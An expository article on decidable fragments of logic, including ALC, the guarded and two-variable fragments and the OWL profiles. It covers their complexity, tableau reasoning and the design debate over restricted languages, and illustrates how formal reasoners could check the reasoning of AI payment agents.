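# Decidable fragments of knowledge representation languages and the verification of AI reasoning

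## Formal languages, decidability and verification

A knowledge representation language is a formal language for recording facts and general statements about a subject so that a program can draw conclusions from them. Hospitals use such languages for medical vocabularies, and companies use them for rules about who may open which file. Logicians divide many of these languages into nested parts, called fragments, by limiting which expressions a writer may use. In some fragments, a given kind of question is decidable, meaning that one algorithm can answer every question of that kind. In the full language there is often no such algorithm. The division matters for artificial intelligence because there is no guarantee that the conclusions of a language model, which produces text by predicting it, follow from its premises. A reasoner, a program that derives conclusions from formal statements, can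 provide that guarantee for whatever part of a problem fits inside a decidable fragment.

### A knowledge base of five lines

A knowledge base is the set of statements from which a reasoner works. Here is a small one, in English, about software agents in a company's payments office:

1. Every payment agent is a software agent.
2. Every software agent has at least one supervisor.
3. Everyone who supervises a payment agent is an employee.
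4. Teller is a payment agent.
5. Mira supervises Teller.

Lines 1 to 3 are general statements and lines 4 and 5 are particular facts. (Description logics, a family of logics for describing classes of things and the relations between them, have a compact notation for such lines.)

A knowledge base entails a statement when the statement is true in every situation where the whole knowledge base is true. A situation is any collection of individuals, together with any choice of who is a payment agent, who supervises whom and so on. Lines 3, 4 and 5 entail that Mira is an employee. The five lines do not entail that Mira is human, since they are all true in a situation where Mira is a program that the company counts as an employee and that supervises itself. They also do not entail that Mira is Teller's only supervisor, because a missing fact counts here as unknown rather than false.

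A set of statements is satisfiable if at least one situation makes them all true. If the language has negation, a knowledge base K entails a statement φ exactly when K together with "not φ" is unsatisfiable, so a test for either property can serve as a test for the other. To find out whether Mira must be an employee, a reasoner can add "Mira is not an employee" and look for a situation that fits all six lines. No such situation exists, so Mira must be an employee. If K is itself unsatisfiable, it entails every statement, because there is no situation in which K is true and the statement is false. Contradictory payment rules would entail both that a given payment is permitted and that it is forbidden. It therefore makes sense to test a knowledge base for satisfiability before asking it anything else.

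A reasoner is sound if it derives only statements that follow, and complete if it derives all of them. For example, a reasoner that can only chain together statements of the form "every A is a B" is sound but incomplete. It will find that Teller is a software agent but miss that Mira is an employee. A reasoner that answers yes to every question is complete but useless. Which failing does more harm depends on how people use the answers. Suppose a payments program asks whether it follows from the rules that a payment is forbidden, and pays whenever the answer is no. An incomplete reasoner will let forbidden payments through, even if it is sound. The word "sound" can be confusing here, because engineers call a guard (a program that inspects an output before use and blocks or passes it) sound when it stops everything forbidden. In this example, the soundness of the guard depends on the completeness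 of the reasoner inside it.

### Questions that an algorithm can always answer

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the right answer on every question in the class. Any one question has a trivial algorithm, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no", even if nobody knows which is right. Decidability is therefore a substantive requirement only when one program must handle infinitely many inputs. The usual account of what counts as an algorithm is the Church–Turing thesis. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) states it as the claim that the effectively calculable sets are those a Turing machine can decide. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory and time.

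Propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", is decidable. With n basic statements there are 2ⁿ ways to make each of them true or false, and a program can try them all. First-order logic adds "every" and "some", along with relations between individuals. All five lines above fit into it. Line 3, for instance, becomes

∀x ∀y ((Supervises(x, y) ∧ PaymentAgent(y)) → Employee(x)),

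which reads: for all x and y, if x supervises y and y is a payment agent, then x is an employee.

David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked in 1928 for an algorithm that would decide whether any given first-order statement is true in every situation. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. One proof starts by showing that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If such a program H existed, we could use it to build a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to determine whether that program halts when run on its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if the program would halt and halting if it would not. Run on its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. For any program and input, however, one can write first-order statements that describe the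 program's steps and entail "the program halts" exactly when it does. An algorithm for first-order entailment would therefore give us H, so there can be no such algorithm.

By Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, every statement that first-order premises entail has a finite proof from them. A program that lists all possible proofs in order of length will therefore eventually find a proof of any entailed statement. If the statement does not follow from the premises, the program may search forever, and there may never be any sign of whether a proof is still to come. Logicians therefore call first-order entailment semi-decidable.

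Adding "every supervisor is a software agent" to the five lines can make a reasoner run forever when it tries to construct a situation that fits them. Mira supervises Teller, so Mira is a software agent and needs a supervisor. The reasoner creates one, which is also a software agent and needs another supervisor, and so on without end. A better reasoner would detect that the created individuals have begun to repeat and would close the chain into a loop. In full first-order logic, however, no test for repetition works in every case.

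No program can list every case where a conclusion fails to follow. If one could, alternating between that search and the search for entailments would always give an answer, and first-order entailment would be decidable, which Church and Turing ruled out. Restricting attention to finite situations does not solve the problem. A program can then find any counterexample by checking the finite situations in order of size, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure lists all the statements that are true in every finite situation.

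Programs routinely prove first-order theorems even though first-order logic is undecidable, but there is no guarantee in advance that a program will finish on a given question. In practice, a reasoner has a time limit and returns "unknown" when time runs out. Anyone who builds a safety check on a reasoner has to decide how the check handles that result.

### Fragments and what carries over between them

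A fragment is defined by the forms of statement it allows. For example, one small language allows only "every A is a B" and "x is an A". Lines 1 and 4 belong to it, but lines 2, 3 and 5 do not, because they mention a relation, supervision. To decide whether a knowledge base in this language entails that x belongs to a given class, a program draws an arrow from A to B for each general statement and checks whether a path of arrows leads to that class from a class that x is stated to belong to. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the length of the knowledge base.

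Every statement in a fragment of first-order logic is also a statement of first-order logic, with the same meaning. An algorithm for a larger language therefore works on any fragment of it, with the same guarantees. A guarantee for the fragment does not extend to the larger language, and a single statement from outside the fragment is enough to void it for the whole knowledge base. If questions in the fragment are hard, the larger language is at least as hard, because it contains the same questions.

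Because the rules of a decidable fragment concern form, a program can check each statement and reject any that break them before reasoning begins. The check may reject a statement that has an exact equivalent inside the fragment, since it examines only the form. Merging knowledge bases can also cause problems. If two departments keep theirs within different decidable fragments, the merged file may fall outside both. The guarantee of decidability also applies only to a particular kind of question. An algorithm that decides satisfiability for a fragment may not be able to answer database queries over the same statements.

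### What an answer costs

Decidability promises that the computation will end, without saying when. Complexity theory sorts decidable problems by the time or memory they need as the input grows. The classes that matter for knowledge representation are these, where n is the length of the input and k is some fixed number for each problem:

| Class | What its problems have in common |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm decides them within about nᵏ steps |
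| NP | Every yes answer has a certificate that a program can check within about nᵏ steps |
| PSPACE | An algorithm decides them within about nᵏ units of memory, with no limit on time |
| ExpTime | An algorithm decides them within about 2^(nᵏ) steps |
| NExpTime | Every yes answer has a certificate that a program can check within about 2^(nᵏ) steps |
| N2ExpTime | Every yes answer has a certificate that a program can check within about 2^(2^(nᵏ)) steps |

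Each class in the table contains the ones above it. A certificate is a record of why an answer is right; for a yes answer to a problem in NP, it might be a route that visits every city within budget. At a billion steps a second, a computation of n³ steps on an input of length 60 takes a fifth of a millisecond, while one of 2ⁿ steps takes about 36 years. A computation of 2^(2ⁿ) steps takes nearly 600 years on an input of length 6. Ladha and colleagues describe the customary standard for feasible computation, the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which identifies it with P.

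A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, that is, within nᵏ steps. An argument similar to the one about H and D shows that a sufficiently larger time limit always makes more problems solvable, so P is strictly smaller than ExpTime. A problem that is hard for ExpTime, NExpTime or N2ExpTime therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and this result does not depend on any unproven assumption. It is not known whether ExpTime and NExpTime are different classes.

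NP-hardness gives only a conditional lower bound. Paturi's lecture slides *Fine-grained Complexity* (2022) state that if P differs from NP, none of the hardest problems in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. PSPACE-hardness is similarly conditional on P differing from PSPACE. Whether P differs from NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved that VP and VNP, algebraic analogues of P and NP, are different, but that does not settle the original question.

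Theorists also used to rely on a sharper assumption. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this", where an item may be a variable or its negation. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that for some c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps, with n now the number of variables. As late as 2016 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote, in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), that researchers were unlikely to disprove assumptions of this sort, including a stronger version of the hypothesis, in the near future. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes, apart from a polynomial factor,

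2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where O hides a constant. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is what the hypothesis forbade. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month later.

Many published lower bounds assumed the hypothesis, for example the bound that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among n people takes time exponential in n. Those bounds have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that this does not make them false. The new algorithm also does not speed up some other famous problems in NP, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, it is still about 0.97 at a million variables. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis for years, called the refutation "still a theoretical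 result" in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), but expected that it could lead to much more efficient computing. The refutation has little effect on knowledge representation, because hardness for ExpTime and the classes above it never depended on the hypothesis.

These are all worst-case bounds. They describe how the difficulty of the hardest inputs grows with input length, so they can't be used to predict how long a particular query will take. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The general problem is as hard as any in NP. Keld Helsgaun nevertheless found a route of length 855,597 in March 2003, and by June researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528. Closing the remaining gap, less than a hundredth of one percent, took until May 2004 and showed that Helsgaun's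 route was the shortest. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor. An exact answer was therefore possible on a large instance despite the bad worst case, though it would have been rash to promise one in advance. A bad worst-case bound does rule out a promise of speed on every input, and that matters more when someone hostile can choose the input.

### Four meanings of "verified"

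People apply the word "verified" to quite different achievements, and a proof of one is easily taken for a proof of another.

Sometimes people verify the rules themselves. Lines 1 to 3 entail that every payment agent has a supervisor who is an employee, because a payment agent is a software agent, every software agent has a supervisor, and whoever supervises a payment agent is an employee. This holds for Teller and for any payment agent the company adds next year. The entailment is a fact about the text of the rules, whether or not a computer ever runs them.

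A verified reasoner is a program with a proof that it answers correctly on every input its language allows. Although no general method can decide whether every program halts, it may still be possible to prove a particular program correct. Such proofs often use Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The weak point is the statement being proved. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) observes that a person may encode a theorem wrongly, in which case Lean will check a proof of something they didn't intend. If the formal definition of "follows from" is wrong, a proof about a reasoner may not show that its answers are correct.

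Verifying a single answer takes much less than verifying the reasoner. If the reasoner prints the steps from lines 3, 4 and 5 to "Mira is an employee", a short, simple program can check them, and bugs in the reasoner no longer matter for that answer. If the answer is no, the reasoner can instead describe a situation in which all five lines are true and the proposed conclusion is false. Checking one answer gives no assurance about the next.

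In a verified system, the agent, the rules, the reasoner, the data and the people around them would together behave safely. Suppose Mira left the company on Friday and nobody has changed line 5. The rules still have their property, the reasoner is still correct, and a certificate shows that "Mira is an employee" follows from the five lines. But that statement is now false, and Teller is making payments with no employee in charge. Even if line 5 were accurate, Teller could make such payments if it had a second route to the bank that bypassed the reasoner. A proof that covered these cases would need premises about staff records and network connections, and someone would have to check whether those premises were true.

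## How restricting a language makes its reasoning decidable

First-order logic lets a writer connect any number of individuals in any pattern, so there is no limit on how far a program may have to search for a situation that fits the statements. Decidable fragments restrict these patterns. The description logic ALC restricts them so much that a person can follow its reasoning by hand, and many larger description logics extend it.

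### The description logic ALC

Manfred Schmidt-Schauß and Gert Smolka introduced ALC in 1991. Glimm and Kazakov write in *Classical Algorithms for Reasoning and Explanation in Description Logics* that some people regard it as the smallest sensible language for knowledge representation. Its vocabulary has concept names for classes (such as Employee), role names for two-place relations (such as hasSupervisor), and names for individuals (such as teller). If the pair (x, y) is in the relation r, then y is called an r-successor of x.

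From concept names a writer builds larger concepts:

| Concept | Individuals that belong to it |
|---|---|
| ⊤ | All individuals |
| ⊥ | None |
| ¬C | Those that are not in C |
| C ⊓ D | Those in both C and D |
| C ⊔ D | Those in C or D or both |
| ∃r.C | Those with at least one r-successor in C |
| ∀r.C | Those whose r-successors are all in C |

A general statement has the form C ⊑ D, which means that every C is a D. A particular fact has the form C(a) or r(a, b). The five lines about the payments office become:

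1. PaymentAgent ⊑ SoftwareAgent
2. SoftwareAgent ⊑ ∃hasSupervisor.⊤
3. PaymentAgent ⊑ ∀hasSupervisor.Employee
4. PaymentAgent(teller)
5. hasSupervisor(teller, mira)

An individual with no r-successors belongs to ∀r.C, whatever C is. Line 3 alone would therefore allow a payment agent with no supervisor, but line 2 rules that out.

ALC's main limitation is that it has no variables. It therefore cannot express the rule "nobody approves a payment that they requested", which requires comparing the people at the ends of two relations.

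### Building a situation step by step

A tableau algorithm tests whether a concept is satisfiable by trying to build a situation in which something belongs to it. It first pushes negations inward until they apply only to concept names. For instance, ¬∀r.C becomes ∃r.¬C. It then creates one individual, whose label (the list of concepts it must belong to) contains the concept under test, and applies four rules, which Baader and Sattler (2000), in *An Overview of Tableau Algorithms for Description Logics*, set out as follows:

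- If the label of x contains C ⊓ D, add both C and D to it.
- If the label contains C ⊔ D but neither C nor D, try adding C. If that leads to a contradiction, go back and try D.
- If the label contains ∃r.C and x has no r-successor with C in its label, create one.
- If the label contains ∀r.C, add C to the label of every r-successor of x.

A contradiction, or clash, occurs when one label contains both A and ¬A. If some series of choices ends with no clash and no rule left to apply, the individuals created so far form a situation that satisfies the concept, and the answer is "satisfiable". If every series of choices leads to a clash, the answer is "unsatisfiable". For the concept ∃hasSupervisor.Employee ⊓ ∀hasSupervisor.¬Employee, the algorithm creates a supervisor with Employee in its label, and the last rule adds ¬Employee. This is a clash, and there are no other choices to try, so the concept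 is unsatisfiable.

The algorithm always halts on a single concept. The rules add only parts of the original concept, and an individual's label always has fewer nested layers of ∃ and ∀ than its parent's, so the depth of the tree of individuals is limited by the nesting in the original concept. The tree can still be very large. Baader and Sattler give concepts whose length grows in proportion to n but whose trees have 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 individuals. Because separate branches do not affect each other, a program can build and check one branch at a time, reusing the same memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

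General statements remove this reason for halting. C ⊑ D applies to every individual, so the algorithm has to add ¬C ⊔ D to every label, including those of new individuals. Consider the statement A ⊑ ∃r.A, "every A has an r-successor that is an A", and start with an individual x₀ in A:

1. The label of x₀ contains A and ¬A ⊔ ∃r.A. Choosing ¬A gives a clash, so the algorithm adds ∃r.A.
2. To satisfy ∃r.A, it creates an r-successor x₁ with A in its label.
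3. The general statement applies to x₁ too, so the algorithm adds ¬A ⊔ ∃r.A, is again left with ∃r.A, and creates x₂.
4. The same happens at x₂, and so on forever.

The remedy is blocking, in which the algorithm compares a new individual's label with those of its ancestors before expanding it. If some ancestor's label contains everything in the new one, the algorithm does not expand the new individual. In the example, the label of x₁ starts as A and ¬A ⊔ ∃r.A, which x₀ also has, so the algorithm stops there. To turn the unfinished chain into a complete situation, we delete x₁ and redirect its incoming arrow to x₀. This leaves a single individual that is an A and its own r-successor, and the statement is true of it.

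Redirecting the arrow is safe in general. Suppose y is the blocked individual, x the ancestor and z the parent of y. Any ∀r.C in the label of z has already put C into the label of y, and everything in that label is also in the label of x, so x is an acceptable successor for z. The successors of x already meet the requirements on x. An "unsatisfiable" answer is still correct, because blocking only stops the algorithm from adding things, and each clash it finds is a real contradiction. The algorithm must also halt, because an input with m distinct parts allows at most 2ᵐ different labels, so any longer chain contains a repetition. With general statements, satisfiability in ALC is ExpTime-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems that can be solved in exponential time.

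The right blocking test depends on the language, and the wrong one gives wrong answers. Horrocks, Sattler and Tobies (2000) show this for languages with transitive closure in *Practical Reasoning for Very Expressive Description Logics*. In the payments office, the transitive closure of "supervisor" is "superior", which covers a supervisor, a supervisor's supervisor and so on. Suppose Teller must have a superior who is an employee, but neither Teller nor any of Teller's superiors is an employee, which is impossible. A tableau algorithm can provide the required superior either by making the immediate supervisor an employee or by requiring the immediate supervisor to have a superior who is an employee. If it picks the second option, the supervisor's label matches Teller's, so the simple test blocks the supervisor and the program wrongly reports that the concept is satisfiable. A correct program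 has to check that the required employee appears in the loop.

### Finite models and tree-shaped models

A model of some statements is a situation in which they are all true. Blocking works because the same ALC statements are true in a loop and in the endless chain made by following the loop round and adding a fresh copy of the individual each time. Copying paths in this way turns any model of an ALC concept and a set of general statements into a model shaped like a tree, though the tree may be infinite. This is called the tree model property. In a tree each individual has to fit only its parent and its children, so a program can check the requirements locally. The property also limits what ALC can express. Nobody in a tree is their own supervisor, so no satisfiable set of general statements in ALC entails that somebody is.

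ALC also has the finite model property, meaning that every satisfiable set of statements has a finite model. Any fragment of first-order logic with this property is decidable, because a program can alternate between searching for a contradiction and searching for a finite model, and one of the searches must succeed. In full first-order logic both searches can run forever, because some satisfiable statements have only infinite models.

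A language can lack the finite model property and still be decidable. Suppose that every account forwards money to some account, that no account receives money from more than one, and that one account receives none. With n accounts, there would be at least n forwarding links, but at most n − 1 accounts could receive money, each from only one account, so only an infinite set of accounts can satisfy these rules. ALC can express them once it is extended with inverse relations ("receives from" as well as "forwards to") and the restriction "at most one". The extended language is decidable because its models can still take the form of trees. Its reasoner will correctly classify the rules as satisfiable, even though no real bank could satisfy them with its finite number of accounts.

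Logicians have found larger parts of first-order logic that keep one or both of these properties. Hajnal Andréka, Johan van Benthem and István Németi introduced the guarded fragment in 1998. Quantifiers may appear in it only in the forms

∃y (α(x, y) ∧ ψ(x, y)) and ∀y (α(x, y) → ψ(x, y)),

where x and y may each stand for several variables. The formula α must be atomic, a single relation applied to variables, and must contain every free variable of ψ. Logicians call α a guard, which has nothing to do with the guard programs that inspect an AI system's output. *One-Dimensional Guarded Fragments* (2019) describes the fragment as a generalization of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, that also extends some standard description logics. Unlike ALC, it allows relations with more than two places. If Approves(x, y, z) means that x approves payment y to z, then "whoever approves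 a payment is an employee" is

∀x ∀y ∀z (Approves(x, y, z) → Employee(x)).

A guarded statement can only examine groups of individuals that a single fact connects. Copying those groups one at a time and joining the copies where they share members gives a tree of small clusters, and no guarded statement can distinguish it from the original situation. Erich Grädel proved that the guarded fragment also has the finite model property and that satisfiability in it is complete for 2ExpTime, the class of problems that an algorithm can decide within about 2^(2^(nᵏ)) steps. The cost falls to ExpTime if there is a fixed limit on the number of variables or on the number of places in a relation. The usual statement that a relation r is transitive,

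∀x ∀y ∀z ((r(x, y) ∧ r(y, z)) → r(x, z)),

is not guarded, because no single atom on the left contains x, y and z. Allowing such statements makes the guarded fragment undecidable.

The two-variable fragment limits the number of variables instead. A writer may use only x and y, but may use each of them repeatedly. "x has a supervisor who has an employee as supervisor" fits, because x can be reused once its first value no longer matters:

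∃y (hasSupervisor(x, y) ∧ ∃x (hasSupervisor(y, x) ∧ Employee(x))).

The two-variable fragment of first-order logic is decidable because every satisfiable statement of length n has a model with at most 2^(cn) individuals, for some fixed c. An algorithm can guess such a model and check it in exponential time, so satisfiability is in NExpTime, and it is also hard for that class. The models need not be trees, since two variables are enough to say that everybody knows everybody, which is false in any tree with more than one individual. With three variables, satisfiability is undecidable. Every ALC statement can be translated into a guarded first-order statement that uses only two variables.

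| Language | What a satisfiable input must have | Cost of testing satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| ALC, one concept with no general statements | A model that is a finite tree | PSPACE-complete |
| ALC with general statements | A finite model, and a tree that may be infinite | ExpTime-complete |
| Two-variable fragment | A finite model of at most exponential size | NExpTime-complete |
| Guarded fragment | A finite model, and one like a tree | 2ExpTime-complete |
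| First-order logic | No guarantee of either | Undecidable |

### How one constructor changes the cost

All the languages in the table are expensive in the worst case. Much smaller languages can be cheap, but the cost can jump when a designer adds a single feature. The classic example comes from Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*. They studied subsumption, the question of whether every member of one concept must be a member of another. Their smaller language, FL⁻, has only three ways to build concepts:

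- (AND C D) means C ⊓ D.
- (ALL r C) means ∀r.C.
- (SOME r) means ∃r.⊤, "has at least one r-successor".

The larger language, FL, adds one constructor for relations, (RESTR r C), which limits the relation r to successors in C. For example, (RESTR child male) means "son" and can be used to describe a person whose sons are all lawyers.

To test in FL⁻ whether concept a subsumes concept b, a program flattens nested ANDs and merges ALL-parts that have the same relation. It then checks that each part of a has a match in b. If the part is a concept name or a SOME-part, the same part must occur in b. If it is (ALL r C), b must contain a part (ALL r D) such that C subsumes D, which the program tests in the same way. Brachman and Levesque proved that this procedure is sound and complete, and that it takes about n² steps for concepts of length n.

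Comparing descriptions part by part can miss implications in FL. Suppose all of someone's children are rich, and all of their rich children are doctors. Then all their children are doctors, but neither part of the description implies this on its own. FL also contains an implicit "or" and "not", since (ALL (RESTR r C) D) means the same as ∀r.(¬C ⊔ D). Brachman and Levesque used this to translate propositional logic into FL.

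Their translation starts with clauses, such as "p or not q". Let an individual y represent a choice of truth values, with p true at y if y has an R-successor in the class p. The clause becomes

(AND (ALL (RESTR R p) A) (SOME (RESTR R q))).

If none of y's R-successors is in A, the first part holds only when y has no R-successor in p, which means p is false. The second part holds when q is true. So y belongs to this concept exactly when the clause is false at y.

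A formula α that joins several clauses with "and" becomes a concept. An individual x belongs to this concept when every S-successor of x that makes some clause of α false, or has an R-successor in A, is in the class B. Every S-successor of x outside B therefore represents truth values that make α true. If α entails β, those truth values also make β true, so the concept for β subsumes the concept for α. If α does not entail β, some choice of truth values makes α true and β false. An individual x whose only S-successor is outside B and represents this choice belongs to the concept for α but not to the concept for β, so subsumption fails.

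A quick algorithm for subsumption in FL would therefore be a quick algorithm for propositional entailment. One case of entailment is whether α entails "p and not p", which is true exactly when α is unsatisfiable. Testing unsatisfiability is as hard as any problem in co-NP, the class of problems for which every no answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Subsumption in FL is thus co-NP-hard, and it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. (The 1984 paper says co-NP-complete. The revised account by Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, says only co-NP-hard.)

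It is hard to guess which features will have this effect. Brachman and Levesque found that FL⁻ stays tractable with two additions that seem riskier, a constructor for "at least n" and one for chains of relations, which together can express "has at least two grandchildren". In *Computational Complexity of Terminological Reasoning in BACK* (1988), Nebel showed that some features make reasoning intractable only in combination. FL⁻ stays tractable with either the pair "at least n" and "at most n" or a way of forming narrower relations from broader ones, but with all three it becomes co-NP-hard.

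A staffing problem illustrates Nebel's proof. Suppose a payment needs a legal reviewer, a security reviewer and several other kinds of reviewer, and the descriptions of these posts prevent one person from holding every post in certain groups. Even deciding whether two people can fill all the posts is NP-complete, and a complete subsumption test has to solve that problem. The result also refuted a published conjecture that KANDOR, a working system of the time, had a complete and tractable algorithm.

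### When harmless features make a language undecidable

Combining features can also make reasoning undecidable. ALC remains decidable with transitive relations, such as "superior", and statements that one relation is part of another, such as "every supervisor is a superior". It also remains decidable with numerical limits, such as "at most three supervisors". But Horrocks and colleagues proved that satisfiability becomes undecidable if the language has all of these features and the limits may apply to transitive relations, as they would if the payments office wanted the rule "no agent has more than three superiors".

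Their proof uses a tiling problem. Given finitely many types of square tile, with rules about which types may lie side by side and which may lie one above the other, can we cover an infinite grid that extends to the right and upward? Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no algorithm can answer this for every set of tiles. If a description logic can describe the grid, a reasoner that always reaches a correct answer in that logic would solve the tiling problem, so no such reasoner can exist.

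The difficulty in describing a grid is to make "one step right, then one up" arrive at the same point as "one step up, then one right". ALC can't do this, because in a tree the two paths end at different individuals. Horrocks and colleagues divide the grid points into four disjoint classes, A, B, C and D, which alternate in both directions. They also alternate between two relations for steps to the right, X₁ and X₂, and two for steps upward, Y₁ and Y₂. The statement for A is

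A ⊑ ¬B ⊓ ¬C ⊓ ¬D ⊓ ∃X₁.B ⊓ ∃Y₁.C ⊓ ≤3 S₁₁,

where S₁₁ is a transitive relation that includes X₁ and Y₁, and ≤3 S₁₁ means "at most three S₁₁-successors".

Each point in A has a point in B to its right and a point in C above it. The statements for B and C require a point in D above the point in B and a point in D to the right of the point in C. All of these steps belong to the transitive relation S₁₁, so the starting point has S₁₁-successors in B, C and D. The classes are disjoint, so if the two paths to D ended at different points, there would be four successors. The limit is three, so both paths must end at the same point. Steps beyond D use X₂ and Y₂, which are not part of S₁₁, so in the intended grid the count stays at three. Three similar statements, with their own transitive relations, make the paths from points in B, C and D meet in the same way, which completes the grid. The rules for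 matching tiles are easy to add.

The usual remedy is to allow limits on numbers only for simple relations, meaning those that are not transitive and do not include a transitive relation. This permits "at most three supervisors" but not "at most three superiors". *Practical Reasoning for Expressive Description Logics*, a companion paper, makes the same argument for a language that also has inverse relations, and the decidable version of the Web Ontology Language, OWL, imposes the same restriction. Grandi's *On Decidability of Expressive Description Logics with Composition of Roles* reports that ALC stays decidable when limits apply to chains of relations, as in "at most three supervisors of supervisors", but becomes undecidable when inverse relations are also added. A designer therefore needs a separate decidability proof for each new combination of features.

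### The dispute over restriction

These results left designers of knowledge representation systems with an awkward choice between incomplete reasoning and a less expressive language. Baader and Sattler recount that the early systems, descendants of KL-ONE, used fast matching algorithms that missed some subsumptions, sometimes without their designers knowing. In 1989 Schmidt-Schauß proved that KL-ONE's language was undecidable. The designers of two later systems, BACK and LOOM, responded by calling incompleteness a feature, while those of CLASSIC chose a small language with an almost complete polynomial algorithm.

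Levesque and Brachman had made the case for restriction in 1985. They compare a mathematician, who can leave a theorem prover running for months, with a robot that has to find out whether it is raining before it acts. The robot calls the reasoner as a subroutine, so if the reasoner gets stuck on a minor question, the robot does too. They don't consider good average speed enough, because nobody could say what an average question was. They also reject time limits. Answering "unknown" when time runs out is a milder error than answering "yes" when the answer is "no", but the answers then depend on the inner workings of one program, and it is very hard to specify what they mean. If the language is small enough, the system can compute exactly what follows from its statements, but the language cannot express some kinds of uncertainty. For example, an ordinary database can record that Mira supervises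 Teller, but not that either Mira or a colleague does.

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied from experience with NIKL, one of the restricted systems. Users still needed the concepts that NIKL could not express, so they built them outside it. For example, the medical program XPLAIN explained treatment with the heart drug digitalis, and another, ABEL, explained disorders of the body's acids and salts. The original versions shared a notion of causality and could share software, including the English text generator. NIKL could not represent much of what the programs needed, so the people who rewrote them in NIKL invented separate workarounds, which made the new versions incompatible. NIKL could classify fewer than a third of ABEL's concepts. The rest were either natural kinds, which have no exact definition in any language, or concepts whose definitions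 NIKL could not express.

This objection matters for safety because if a payment rule does not fit the language, somebody will probably write it as ordinary program code, which proofs about the reasoner don't cover. But Doyle and Patil's evidence concerns very weak languages. NIKL could not define a legally employable person as someone of working age who is a citizen or a legal immigrant, because it had no "or" in definitions. ALC can, because it has "or" and "not". ALC still cannot express other examples on their list, such as an urgent message (one that needs a reply within an hour of arrival) or the weight of a shipment as the sum of the weights of its items. Their case is therefore stronger against languages as small as FL⁻ than against decidable languages in general.

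Doyle and Patil also argue that worst-case time is the wrong measure of a reasoner's value. An answer usually loses value gradually as it gets later, and its value depends on what it is for. Few people would lose their jobs over a single missed deadline, and Doyle and Patil see no reason to be stricter with every reasoner. A program can run the reasoner as a separate process and interrupt it when it needs to act. They accept that a worst-case limit may be reasonable in some exceptionally critical applications, but they don't want a general-purpose system designed around those applications. They would rather have a fully expressive language and tolerate incomplete answers.

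Designers of reasoners in the 1990s followed neither recommendation. They kept soundness and completeness, as Levesque and Brachman wanted, but accepted logics with exponential worst cases. According to Baader and Sattler, the first tableau-based systems performed acceptably and later ones, such as FaCT, did better. Much of the improvement came from avoiding repeated work. Suppose a label contains n unrelated disjunctions, along with ∃r.(A ⊓ B) and ∀r.¬A, which contradict each other. A naive program picks one side of each disjunction, finds the contradiction, changes one choice and finds the contradiction again, up to 2ⁿ times. A program that uses backjumping records which choices each item in a label depends on. The contradiction here depends on none of the n choices, so the program skips the remaining combinations.

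Horrocks and colleagues report the effect of backjumping on a medical knowledge base of about 3,000 concepts from the European Galen project. Without it, FaCT and a similar program called DLP could not finish some individual tests in several weeks of processor time. With it, each program classified the entire knowledge base in under 100 seconds. This is good evidence for Doyle and Patil's view that the worst case is a poor guide to ordinary use. A comparison between two extensions of ALC also supports this view. Both are ExpTime-complete, but programs for the one with transitive relations ran well on realistic problems, while the one with transitive closure was still troublesome in 2000.

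The same experiment supports Levesque and Brachman's worry about promises. The Galen knowledge base was the same in the run that took seconds and the run that was unfinished after weeks. Optimizations can also interfere with each other. When the developers of FaCT added a popular rule of thumb for choosing which disjunction to try first, the program often became much slower, because the new order made backjumping less effective. Such a reasoner will eventually halt, but anyone who uses one to control an agent's actions still has to set a time limit. Whether a hard question gets an answer or an "unknown" may then depend on the version of the software.

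## The Web Ontology Language and its nested parts

The Web Ontology Language (OWL) has several parts, each with a different guarantee about reasoning. An ontology is a set of formal statements, called axioms, that define the terms of a subject and relate them to each other. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published OWL in 2004 and later a second version, OWL 2. Biologists and hospitals use it heavily. *Whelk*, by Balhoff and Mungall, gives the Gene Ontology and the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT as examples.

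OWL 2 Full is the unrestricted language, and OWL 2 DL restricts it to make reasoning decidable. OWL 2 DL contains three smaller languages, EL, QL and RL, which W3C calls profiles. Logicians would call them fragments, as *The DL-Lite Family and Relations* (Artale, Calvanese and colleagues, 2014) points out. All three allow the axiom "every payment agent is a software agent", but no profile contains another, because each allows axioms that the others do not.

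| Part | Main use | Worst-case cost | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 Full | Unrestricted description | Undecidable | Incomplete methods |
| OWL 2 DL | Complete reasoning in a rich language | N2ExpTime-complete | Tableau |
| EL | Classifying large vocabularies | Polynomial | Saturation |
| QL | Querying large databases | Polynomial; queries need only logarithmic memory in the size of the data | Query rewriting |
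| RL | Deriving facts about many individuals | Polynomial in the size of the data | Rules |

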